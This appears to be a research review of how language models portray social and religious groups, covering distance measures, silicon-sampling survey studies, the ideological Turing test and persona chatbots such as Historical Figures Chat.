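It is calculated by adding up the differences between the two proportions for each answer, ignoring minus signs, and halving the total. The total is halved because every respondent who moves from one answer to another changes two proportions. The result equals the share of responses that would have to change to turn one set into the other, and runs from 0, when the proportions are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no answer in common.

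Suppose 55% of a group supports a policy and 45% opposes it. A portrait that splits the group evenly misses by ½ (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. A "typical member" portrait, which always gives the majority's answer, misses by ½ (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. In a more united group the order reverses:

| The group's actual split | Even 50/50 portrait misses by | "Typical member" portrait misses by |
|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
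| 75/25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90/10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

If the majority's share of a group is p, an even portrait, which looks neutral, is off by p − 0.5, and a stereotype that shows every member as typical is off by 1 − p. The even portrait is therefore more accurate when the majority is smaller than 75%, and the stereotype is more accurate when it is larger. Telling a model only to be balanced, or only to be realistic, will make its portraits of some groups more accurate and others less accurate.

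The same formula measures how much accuracy is lost when a filter removes a hostile view. Suppose 40% of group A are hostile to group B, 35% are indifferent and 25% are friendly. If a filter removes the hostile answers and the model keeps the other two in the same ratio, about 58% of its responses will be indifferent and 42% friendly. The distance is ½ (0.40 + 0.23 + 0.17) = 0.40, which equals the share of the group whose view was removed. This holds for any numbers, because the remaining answers must gain what the removed one lost. Accuracy by this measure therefore falls only slightly when 2% of the group hold the filtered view, but severely when most of the group do.

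These figures describe many responses, but most chatbot users see only one. A single answer can still be faithful to the group's distribution of views if it states the proportions, for example by saying that about nine in ten members hold a view and explaining why the others don't. Attributing views to members in this way is often easier than imitating them one at a time.

### What a small distance can hide

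In the 90/10 group, the typical-member portrait is off by only 0.10, yet it leaves out every dissenter. Wu and Bodhwani give a similar example in which 70%, 20% and 10% of a subgroup choose three different answers. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% is also off by only 0.10, but nobody reading its output would learn that anyone chose the third answer. They recommend reporting separately how a model treats uncommon answers.

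Errors about subgroups can also cancel out. Suppose a group has equal numbers of older and younger members, and 80% of the older members and 20% of the younger ones support a policy. A model that reverses these two figures would produce the correct overall estimate of 50%, but its estimate for each age group would be off by 60 percentage points.

Total variation ignores how far apart the answers are. Suppose a survey asks how people feel about a rival group, on a five-point scale from "very cold" to "very warm". A model that moves 20% of respondents from "very cold" to "cold" gets the same distance, 0.20, as one that moves them to "very warm". Wasserstein distance multiplies the share that moves by how far it moves, so the first error counts as 0.2 steps and the second as 0.8. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) used Wasserstein distance for political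 survey questions with ordered answers, and total variation for open questions such as "name something people read".

Steering a model towards a group may change its answers a lot without making them more accurate, so Wu and Bodhwani compare how far the answers are from the group's real answers before and after steering. Suppose a group splits 70/30 on a question and a model answers 50/50 by default, an error of 0.20. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model gives the majority's answer every time, an error of 0.30. It moved in the right direction but overshot, so the persona made it less accurate.

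A method that matches each group fairly well can still blur the differences between groups. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how much simulated respondents from different countries differed from each other, as a percentage of how much real ones did. Below 100%, countries look too alike, and above it their differences look exaggerated, which Chae and colleagues call caricature. Giving each simulated person a detailed profile of personality, beliefs and habits usually came closest to the real answers within each country, but kept only 14% to 59% of the differences between countries. A much simpler prompt, which said only that the person was born and lived in the country, exaggerated the differences to between 184% and 501%.

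Part of the first result may come from how the researchers made the profiles. They drew people's traits from the same list for every country, which would tend to make countries look alike. Their measure also doesn't account for the direction of the differences between countries, so a model that swapped the opinions of Kenya and Germany could still score 100%.

### The average member, the official doctrine or the best defender

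The Catholic Church teaches that artificial contraception is wrong, but most American Catholics disagree. A description of "the Catholic view" would be very different depending on whether it followed the Church's teaching, the opinions of its members, or the philosophers who best defend the teaching.

The wording of a request often determines what a faithful answer should contain. "What does the Church teach about contraception?" calls for the doctrine, "What do American Catholics think about it?" calls for the distribution of their views, and "What is the best case for the Church's position?" calls for the argument a skilled defender would make. Vague requests, such as "How do Catholics see contraception?", are harder. A good answer would give both the teaching and the rate of dissent, and distinguish the two.

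Each target distorts the group in its own way. An average can describe no actual member, as when half of a group rates another group at 0, the other half rates it at 100, and the model answers 50. Official doctrine overstates agreement, and many groups, such as atheists or rural voters, have no body that could issue it. The best defender gives stronger arguments than members actually give. For example, a member who distrusts atheists may have no argument beyond "I just don't trust them". A model that supplies a careful argument about the religious foundations of morality makes the group look more reflective than it is. But if many members do hold that argument, leaving it out makes them look merely prejudiced.

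Representing a group through one of its defenders also means choosing a faction within it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) considers how an outsider might imitate a libertarian. The outsider could follow Robert Nozick, who argued from natural rights, or David Friedman, who argued that free markets have better results. Either way, some libertarians could fairly object that the imitation doesn't represent their views.

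*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) criticises attempts to represent disagreement as a list of viewpoints, because a list separates each view from the social position behind it. The paper suggests tying views to roles. In a hospital, for instance, a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties and draw on different evidence. In the Catholic Church, this would mean reporting a bishop's views as those of a bishop and a parishioner's as those of a parishioner, so that neither is taken to represent Catholics as a whole. Numbers would still be needed, since there are far more parishioners than bishops.

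A portrait of a group can have the right target and the right proportions but still attribute the wrong reasons to people. Two people may both oppose a new mosque, one because of traffic and the other because of hostility to Muslims, and a survey that records only "oppose" can't distinguish them. Wu and Bodhwani note that matching people's answers is not evidence of matching their reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found a similar gap when it studied how well models follow the values of particular organisations in making decisions. In one field, models reached similar accuracy in their final answers even though they differed widely in how closely their decision process followed those values.

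### Insiders and outsiders

A language model learns about a group from what its members write and from what outsiders write about it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, argue that training favours the outsiders' view, because online text rarely states who wrote it. A blind person who writes about immigration usually doesn't mention being blind, so the model can't connect the opinion with blindness. When a text does contain the words "a blind person", a sighted author may well have written it.

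In 2023, researchers asked people to answer questions as themselves and to imitate members of other groups, then compared both sets of answers with those of four models. When asked what life is like in America as a person with impaired vision, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for a non-binary person and 23 for a white person. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 centered its answer on the impairment, describing its views as "rooted more in the sounds, words, and feelings described to me".

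The effect varied by group and question, and it disappeared when the models judged whether a message was offensive. All four models are now old. The argument applies to learning from ordinary online text, so training on answers from known members of a group might avoid the problem. Replacing the label with a name was a partial remedy. Models told to answer as "Darnell Pierre" often gave answers closer to Black men's own than models told to answer as "a Black man" did, perhaps because names appear next to what people write more often than labels do.

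Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also trace flattening to training. A model learns to produce likely text, so repeated requests tend to return the most common answer instead of the full range. The models often described being non-binary as a struggle to have others respect one's pronouns, while one human participant explained that they used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about disputes over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

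Outsiders' portraits of a group are likely to be least reliable when the outsiders dislike it. The anthropologist Susan Harding did fieldwork among fundamentalist Baptists in the United States. In her 1991 essay *Representing Fundamentalism*, she argued that scholars had learned to question demeaning portraits of people whom colonialism or racism had marginalised, but seldom extended the same care to fundamentalists. Fundamentalists served as the "repugnant cultural other", a group cast as backward so that secular people could define themselves as modern, and portraits of them therefore reflected how secular people saw themselves.

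Harding's alternative was long and close contact. Harding writes in *the ethnographic act* that fieldwork means listening "as generously as possible" and learning to converse with people in their own terms. One risk is starting to have spiritual experiences like those of the people being studied. The aim is to understand a belief well enough to explain how it makes sense to those who hold it, which doesn't require agreeing with them.

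The anthropologist's approach has a drawback, because it depends on which people the anthropologist listens to. ziasudra (2005), in *Fundamentalism As Discourse*, quotes Harding's later book on the preacher Jerry Falwell, which focuses mainly on preachers because they have the fullest command of the community's language and stories. Listening to preachers is a sound way to learn how that language works, but it gives poor evidence of how many churchgoers agree with them.

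Thorold (2005), another anthropologist, warns that sliding into cultural relativism can blind anthropologists to the dangers of fundamentalism. Thorold's answer is to keep doing fieldwork and listening to people on the margins. In the villages Thorold describes, fundamentalists had opened new mosques, but many stood empty because villagers had returned to the Sufi mosques, where they could practise their religion more freely. Someone who interviewed only the new preachers would have given a sympathetic insider's account of a view most villagers had rejected.

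Insiders' accounts of their own group are not neutral either. They may hide a prejudice from a researcher or exaggerate their piety. A faithful portrait matches what members believe, and what they say about themselves is the best evidence of that, but it is sometimes misleading. Anonymous surveys and records of how people behave can help correct it.

### Speaking for others

People may object to even an accurate portrait of a group because of who is giving it. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. The essay begins with the case of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who had written first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to "move over" because such books made it harder for their own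 to get attention.

Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects how listeners understand and weigh what the speaker says, and that privileged people who speak for others have often strengthened the hierarchy they meant to challenge. But Alcoff rejects the conclusion that people should speak only for themselves, because that would prevent a great deal of useful advocacy and give a convenient excuse to those who would rather do nothing. Alcoff recommends that people who want to speak for others examine their motives, consider how their own position affects what they say, stay accountable for it, and look at the effects of their words.

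Persona prompting is close to what Cameron did, since the model writes "I" on behalf of someone else. Changing "I" to "many members say" makes the attribution clearer, but Alcoff considers the line between speaking for others and speaking about them blurred, because a description can also replace people's own words. Accountability is the hardest of Alcoff's conditions for a chatbot to meet. A Native Canadian writer could confront Cameron at a book fair, but if a chatbot misdescribes a group in a private conversation, the group's members will probably never find out.

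This objection is weaker when the AI isn't replacing group members who would otherwise have been consulted. A student who asks a chatbot how Jehovah's Witnesses see blood transfusions probably wouldn't have asked a Witness instead. But a company that surveys simulated Black customers in place of real ones has removed real people from a decision that affects them. Whether this wrongs them even when the simulation is accurate is a question about recognition and epistemic injustice, which belongs with the moral arguments.

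### Members who disagree with their own group

Internal minorities are members of a group who dissent from its dominant view or are harmed by it. Political philosophers have mostly discussed them in debates about whether governments should give special rights to cultural and religious minorities.

Susan Moller Okin's essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) argued that group rights for minority cultures can harm women inside the group. Many of the customs that groups want to protect concern marriage, divorce and family life, where women have the most at stake. But the leaders who negotiate for the group are mostly older men. Okin wanted women, especially young women, to take part in these negotiations, because older women often help enforce the customs.

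Several critics objected to how Okin herself portrayed these women. Azizah al-Hibri, a scholar of Islamic law, argued that Okin wrote from the standpoint of a dominant Western culture and treated Muslim women as objects of discussion. Bhikhu Parekh pointed out that many women in such communities defend their way of life, and that it is patronising to assume they must have been misled. These objections show that an outsider can misrepresent internal minorities by inventing dissent as well as by leaving it out.

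Chandran Kukathas shared some of Okin's suspicion of group leaders. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argued that groups are always changing and contain conflicts of interest, including between elites and ordinary members, so the law should not give rights to groups as such. But he also thought the state should generally leave groups alone, even illiberal ones, as long as their members are free to leave. Okin replied that this freedom is worth little to a girl with no money, little schooling and no contacts outside the community.

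Okin and Kukathas disagree about what the law should do. Describing a group does not grant anyone rights, so a model can report the group's internal conflicts without settling their dispute. Both writers give reasons not to assume that leaders accurately describe what the group believes.

The freedom to leave also affects how much dissent a survey measures. If 30 people in a community of 100 reject its rules about marriage, and 20 of them leave, 10 of the remaining 80 members dissent, and the measured rate falls from 30% to 12.5%. The lower figure is correct for current members, but it is a poor guide to how people raised in the community feel about its rules. Whether to include former members depends on who counts as a member, which is a problem in social choice theory.

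Reporting dissent in proportion to how common it is may also understate its importance. If 5% of a community objects to a custom and those 5% are the people it harms, giving only their share is accurate but uninformative. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish estimating how common views are from deliberately giving neglected views more room, and ask researchers to state which they are doing. A chatbot could do both by giving the 5% figure and then explaining who the dissenters are and what they object to.

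### The ideological Turing test

One way to check a description of a group is to ask members whether they can tell it from what a real member would say. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed this on the blog Econlib in 2011, in reply to Paul Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. In this ideological version of the Turing test, a person tries to pass for a believer in a view they reject, much as a computer tries to pass for a human in the original.

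In the procedure quoted by Noahpinion (2014), Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers voting. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. A perfect imitator should get about a sixth of the votes, because voters could only guess at random among the six people in the room.

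The test checks some things that a survey comparison can't. An hour of open questions brings out people's reasons, so someone who has memorised only a group's slogans will probably be caught. The test is also less open to flattery than asking members whether they approve of a portrait, because the voters are trying to spot a fake. A model that made evangelicals sound unusually tolerant of atheists might please them but still lose the vote. Passing the test is therefore a demanding aim for Anthropic to have adopted for Claude.

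However, passing shows only that a model can imitate one believable member. Suppose a group splits 55/45 on some policy and a model always plays the same member of the majority. It could pass every time while overstating the majority's share by 45 percentage points. Caplan's version also measures the model against an elite. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his caveat that intellectuals should be compared with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers. A model that passes as a liberal with a doctorate might fail badly at imitating a liberal bus driver.

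Real members who disagree with their group may fail the test. A Republican who supports abortion rights, placed among five who don't, could easily get the most votes as the impostor. Voters judge by what they expect a member to say, so a developer who trained a model to pass would be training it to leave out the group's disagreements. Voters might also pick out a model for openly stating a prejudice that members voice only in private, which would reward understating the group's prejudices.

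Voters may also recognise a chatbot by its style, in which case their votes would not measure how well it understands their beliefs. Rewriting everyone's answers in the same plain style before the vote would reduce this problem. Running separate tests for different kinds of member, including dissenters, with voters drawn from each, would make flattening easier to detect. Finding out how many members hold each view would still require a survey, because imitating a view successfully does not show how common it is.

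## Simulated survey respondents

Surveys are getting more expensive, and fewer people agree to answer them, so some researchers and companies use simulated respondents, which they call silicon sampling. They give a model a persona, such as "a 52-year-old Black woman in Ohio who goes to church every week", along with a survey question, and record the answer. They repeat this with thousands of personas to produce an artificial poll. Real people have often answered the same questions, so researchers can measure how much the simulated answers differ from real ones.

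### Early studies

Argyle and colleagues made the practice known with *Out of One, Many* (2023). They prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with backstories taken from participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The simulated answers to political questions correlated with one another in much the same way as the real ones, according to the summary in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026). Argyle and colleagues called this property algorithmic fidelity.

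Santurkar and colleagues reached a less hopeful result the same year in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They asked several models Pew's opinion questions and compared the answers with those of US demographic groups. Large gaps remained even when they told a model to answer as a member of the group. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) cites their paper as evidence that models are hard to steer towards subgroups.

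Later evidence is also mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, which found that simulated respondents matched people well on some outcomes and misrepresented groups on others. It also describes a commercial success in which PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive had models react to personal-care products that people had already rated in 57 surveys. The models ranked the products by how much people wanted to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice. The Australian university QUT describes another favourable study, in which Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Its predictions correlated strongly with the actual results. Both tasks mainly concern which product or message works better across many people, and a model could do them well while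 misjudging what evangelicals or Black voters think.

Other researchers give the model much more information about one real person to create a digital twin, a simulated respondent whose answers they can compare with that person's own. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that built twins of more than 1,000 people from interview transcripts. The twins reached 85% relative accuracy on the General Social Survey, a large US survey of attitudes. Relative accuracy is the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

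The paper's own results were much weaker. Its 19 studies compared twins with the people they imitated on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms. The model was given each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, yet the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2.

### SimBench

The early studies used different questions and measures, which made them hard to compare. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 existing datasets into a common test. Some are opinion surveys from Africa, Latin America, Europe and the US. Others record how people answered personality questionnaires, resolved moral dilemmas, chose between gambles or rated jokes. The participants come from more than 130 countries. Hu and colleagues tested how well 45 models could predict the share of a population that chose each answer to a question.

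The score compares the model's error with the error of a forecast that gives every answer an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

P is the real set of proportions, Q is the model's prediction and U is the even split. TV is again total variation distance. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction as far off as the even split scores 0. Suppose people split 70/30 on a yes-or-no question, so the even split is off by 0.20. A model that predicts 62/38 is off by 0.08 and scores 60. One that predicts 95/5 is off by 0.25 and scores −25. The formula divides by zero when real people split evenly, so for the published scores Hu and colleagues divided by the average of TV(P, U) over the whole dataset instead.

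Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, so its error was about 60% of the even split's. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0, which means they were less accurate than assuming that every answer was equally common. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Larger models generally scored higher, so today's best may well do better. Longer reasoning made little difference. It raised o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowered Claude's from 40.8 to 39.5.

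Models did best on ordinary opinion questions and worse when predicting what people would do, as in the gambles and moral dilemmas. They did worst on three datasets that measured Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), belief in conspiracy theories, and which jokes people find funny. On these, even the best models often scored below 0.

For a separate test of particular groups, Hu and colleagues took questions from five large surveys and chose those on which groups differed most. They then compared how well five leading models predicted a group's answers and the whole population's answers to the same question. All five did worse on the groups, by between 1.3 and 4.6 points on average. The loss depended on what defined the group:

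| Group defined by | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religion | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

Models had the most trouble with religion and politics, the traits most closely tied to contested views. Hu and colleagues regard these losses as an upper bound because they picked questions that divide groups. The scores also don't show the direction of the error, since a model loses points whether it makes devout people too tolerant or too intolerant.

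### Which groups come out worst

For the polling company Verasight, Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, compared several models' simulated respondents with real survey data. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results. The models' estimates of the public's views of Trump and voting intentions for Congress were off by 4 to 23 percentage points. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and it reached 15 for Black respondents' disapproval of Trump, which the model greatly exaggerated, as Futurism reported.

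*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight's 2026 test of digital twins, reports an average error of 6.6 points for the public as a whole but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The model pulled every group towards an even split. The overall error is lower than any group's because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out when the groups are combined.

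Even the overall figures from simulated surveys were less accurate than ordinary polling in the 2026 Senate elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that, across 14 races, simulated surveys missed the margin between the two main parties by 8.3 points, while averages of real polls on the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.

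Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits commercially if simulated respondents do badly. The Pew Research Center, which also runs surveys, reached a similar conclusion in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and five Pew colleagues (2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

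Academic work supports the pollsters. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, tested three leading models against ten high-quality surveys from the US and Canada, on topics including health, crime, politics and values. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average answer. Suppose 54% of women and 46% of men support a policy, and the overall figure is 50%. Using 50% for both groups is off by 4 points for each. A model that answers 65% for women and 35% for men is right that women are more supportive, but it is off by 11 points for each group.

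Ratto also found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The pattern also appears outside North America. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in Singapore, where simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44.

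### Why differences between groups come out too large or too small

Some of these studies found that models exaggerate differences between groups, and others that models shrink them. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, another part of the Pew report, Smith found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences and to portray some answers as nearly universal. Verasight found that models pulled groups towards the middle, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) reports flattening in US surveys on economic inequality and national identity. Ratto found both effects, depending on the topic.

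These results are compatible, because "flattening" can mean too little variety within a group or too little difference between groups. The same tendency in a model can widen or narrow the gap between groups. The table uses invented figures for two pairs of equal-sized groups to show what happens if a model gives every member the majority's answer or moves every group halfway to an even split.

| Real support | Everyone gives the majority's answer | Every group moves halfway to 50% |
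|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (gap of 20 points) | 100% and 0% (gap of 100) | 55% and 45% (gap of 10) |
| 90% and 60% (gap of 30 points) | 100% and 100% (no gap) | 70% and 55% (gap of 15) |

Giving every simulated respondent their group's majority answer exaggerates the gap between groups when their majorities disagree and erases it when they agree. Pew's finding fits the first case, since groups that answer almost unanimously will look far apart wherever their majorities differ.

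The amount of detail in the persona also matters. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, naming only a person's country exaggerated the differences between countries, while a detailed profile shrank them. A model given only one label bases its answer largely on what it associates with that label. The label has less influence when the persona includes dozens of other facts.

Topic probably matters because people write far more about some group differences than others. Ratto found that models erased differences in access to services and other everyday experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. The internet has far more claims about how men and women differ than about which income groups struggle to see a doctor. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing each error with the training text. *Necessary for What?* suggests a simpler check,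 measuring what share of the variation in real people's answers to each question is explained by the profile and seeing whether the models' errors vary with that share.

Models also simulate people whose beliefs fit together too neatly. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models' answers to 52 attitude questions with people's answers in the 2024 General Social Survey. They measured constraint, meaning how well a person's answers to some questions predict their answers to others. One measure is the share of variation in answers that a single scale, such as left to right, accounts for. If every pair of the 52 questions had a correlation of 0.1, that share would be (1 + 51 × 0.1) / 52, or about 12%, and with a correlation of 0.3 it would be about 31%.

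The simulated people showed substantially more constraint than the real ones, meaning that their views on one issue more strongly predicted their views on others. A poll of them could therefore correctly estimate support for gun control and for legal abortion, but still include too few people who favour one and oppose the other. Such people are often a minority within a political party or a church.

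### What causes the errors

Debiasing could explain some of these errors, but so could a general loss of variety in answers, a tendency to give socially desirable answers, or missing knowledge. Only the debiasing explanation clearly involves a conflict between debiasing and faithful representation.

The best evidence for a loss of variety comes from SimBench. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with versions that had undergone instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, using normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all answers are equally common. For k possible answers with shares p, it is:

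H = −Σ p log p / log k

Instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement rose (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which is roughly a 75/25 split on a yes-or-no question. On the most divided questions, instruction tuning lowered scores.

Hu and colleagues then separated two effects of instruction tuning. It raised scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by narrowing the spread of their answers. The net gain averaged about 4.7 points, so going back to base models would usually make simulated respondents less accurate.

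Reinforcement learning can narrow answers in this way. The training rewards highly rated answers but also penalises a model for moving far from where it started. The ideal result of this trade-off is:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is that answer's rating, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a model starts at 60% "support" and 40% "oppose", and reviewers rate "support" highly enough to multiply its weight by four. The weights become 2.4 and 0.4, so the model answers "support" 86% of the time. If reviewers instead prefer "oppose" by the same amount, the model answers "support" 27% of the time. Training exaggerates the majority in the first case and reverses it in the second. Debiasing could do either, depending on whether reviewers dislike the rare answer or the common one.

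This mechanism applies best when each simulated person gives one answer. In SimBench, the instruction-tuned models instead wrote out percentages, and a model that always gives its most probable answer could still write "55% support, 45% oppose". For the base models, Hu and colleagues used the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model may therefore come from how the researchers measured them.

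If debiasing were the main problem, errors should be largest where the true answer is hostile or disreputable. The very low scores on Machiavellianism and conspiracy beliefs fit this, and Hu and colleagues suspect that safety training stops models from simulating such people. But debiasing doesn't obviously explain the failure on jokes. GPT-4.1 also scored 61.9, far above its average, on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, an unflattering trait. The breakdown by dataset covers only post-trained models, so it can't show that post-training caused the low scores.

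In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison by testing six open models, each with and without alignment (the training that fits a model to human preferences), against people's answers. Alignment changed the results in predictable ways, including their content. However, alignment combines debiasing with the other things developers teach at this stage. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would receive the debiasing examples. Researchers could then ask both copies about questions that divide people equally, some involving hostility to a group and some not.

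Several of the errors in simulated US polls don't look like effects of debiasing. Exaggerating Black Americans' disapproval of Trump is closer to a stereotype, which successful debiasing should reduce. A simple slant to the left should make a model portray Democrats more accurately than Republicans, yet Verasight found somewhat larger errors for Democrats. Training for neutrality might cause the pull towards 50/50, but an even split is also a natural guess for a forecaster who doesn't know the answer.

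Social desirability is hard to separate from debiasing. People tend to give survey answers that make them look good, and a model trained to be considerate might do the same when it plays a respondent. Either effect would produce too few hostile answers about other groups, but only social desirability would also produce too few disreputable answers that concern no group, such as admitting to having lied to get ahead. The low scores on Machiavellianism are therefore better evidence for social desirability than for debiasing.

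Real people also hide some of their views in the surveys used to judge the models. If 40% of a community dislikes another group but a quarter of those people hide it, the survey records 30%. A model that answers 30% is scored as perfectly accurate, even though it understates the dislike by 10 percentage points.

A good deal of evidence suggests that simulated respondents are inaccurate because the model lacks knowledge. Verasight's twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Debiasing would not predict this pattern, because few subjects are more contested than Trump, but missing knowledge would, because few subjects have more polls in the training text. SimBench scores also correlated strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94), and much less with scores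 on competition mathematics (r = 0.48), though the comparison covered only eight models.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, a study of the European Social Survey, reaches a similar conclusion. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that without the country's name, the simulated country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (a median of −0.03). Adding the name raised the median to 0.52. But the model still had only rough information about each country. The European study found that averaging the real answers of neighbouring countries, without a language model, recovered a country's views better than the model did.

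The errors probably have more than one cause, because they are not consistent. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes research on opinion polls that used the term "machine bias" for a combination of systematic error, too little variety, and distortions that change from topic to topic. A fixed political slant would push answers in the same direction on most topics. Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. An inaccurate simulated poll is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that debiasing has made a model unfaithful.

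### What reduces the errors

Simulating more people doesn't reduce the error much. When Verasight increased its simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error, but these errors come from the model, so each new respondent repeats them. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help either, and some made the answers worse.

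Changing how the model gives its answers is more promising. Hu and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted opinion much better when they wrote out percentages than when researchers read off the probability of each answer. PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive had their models reply in ordinary sentences. Software then compared each reply with reference statements, such as statements of strong or weak interest in buying, and converted it into a spread of ratings. This kept the distribution of answers realistic, but opinions about toothpaste may be easier to reproduce than opinions about other people.

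Developers can also fine-tune a model on real people's answers. The Centaur models are Llama models trained further on a large collection of psychology experiments. On SimBench, the Centaur version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.54 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.56, both higher than the base model. Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict divided opinion, while the ordinary version did well mainly where people agree. Centaur's training data did not include opinion surveys, so a model fine-tuned on survey answers might improve more, as *Necessary for What?* also suggests. Hu and colleagues think the best simulators will need to combine both kinds of training.

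A third approach, called rectification, leaves the model alone and corrects its results. Researchers first ask a small number of real people the question, and have the model predict those same people's answers. They then subtract the average error from the large simulated poll:

corrected estimate = simulated average − (model's average for the real people − their actual average)

Suppose 62% of 5,000 simulated respondents support a policy. For 400 real people, the model predicts 61% support, but 49% actually support it. The model overestimates support by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is 50%.

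In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues simulated answers to surveys about nutrition, politics and economics. The simulated answers alone had a bias of 24% to 86%, and rectification cut it to below 5%. For a fixed number of real answers, using most of them for rectification worked far better than using them all for fine-tuning.

Researchers can use rectification without knowing whether debiasing or ignorance produced the error, because it removes the bias either way. But it saves few interviews. If r is the correlation between simulated and real answers, a well-weighted correction gives n real respondents the precision of at most about n / (1 − r²) respondents. With the twins' correlation of 0.2, 400 real respondents would give the precision of about 417. Krsteski and colleagues increased their effective sample size by at most 14%.

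Researchers also have to make the correction separately for each group they want to portray accurately. A survey of 400 Americans might include only four or five Muslims, far too few to show how wrong the model is about Muslims. Interviewing several hundred Muslims would solve the problem, but it would bring back much of the expense that led researchers to simulate respondents.

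## Chatbots that speak as a member of a group

Researchers can compare a simulated poll with a real one. A chatbot that speaks as a refugee or a priest is harder to check, because users can ask it anything and no survey covers most of what they ask. This makes softened answers hard to detect. The chatbot also answers as "I", sometimes to a user from a group that the character dislikes, so a faithful answer may insult the user directly.

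### Historical figures

In January 2023 an app called Historical Figures Chat offered conversations with 20,000 people from history, using OpenAI's GPT-3. Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, asked its Henry Ford about the antisemitic articles that Ford had published. The character replied that they "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them", according to The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023). In other answers, it blamed Ford's reputation on "a few isolated incidents", as quoted by Bunk, and denied that Ford ever hated Jews, as quoted by JNS. The expression of regret has some basis, because Ford signed a public apology in 1927, although others had drafted it. The app's Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS, also voiced regret, with no historical basis.

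The developer, whom JNS names as Chaddha, said the app detected hateful output because "we don't want to spread things that are hateful and harmful for society". The filter applied no matter whose view the app was reporting, so it conflicted with representing hateful people accurately. Each chat opened with a warning that it might be inaccurate, but with no mention that the errors made hateful people look kinder.

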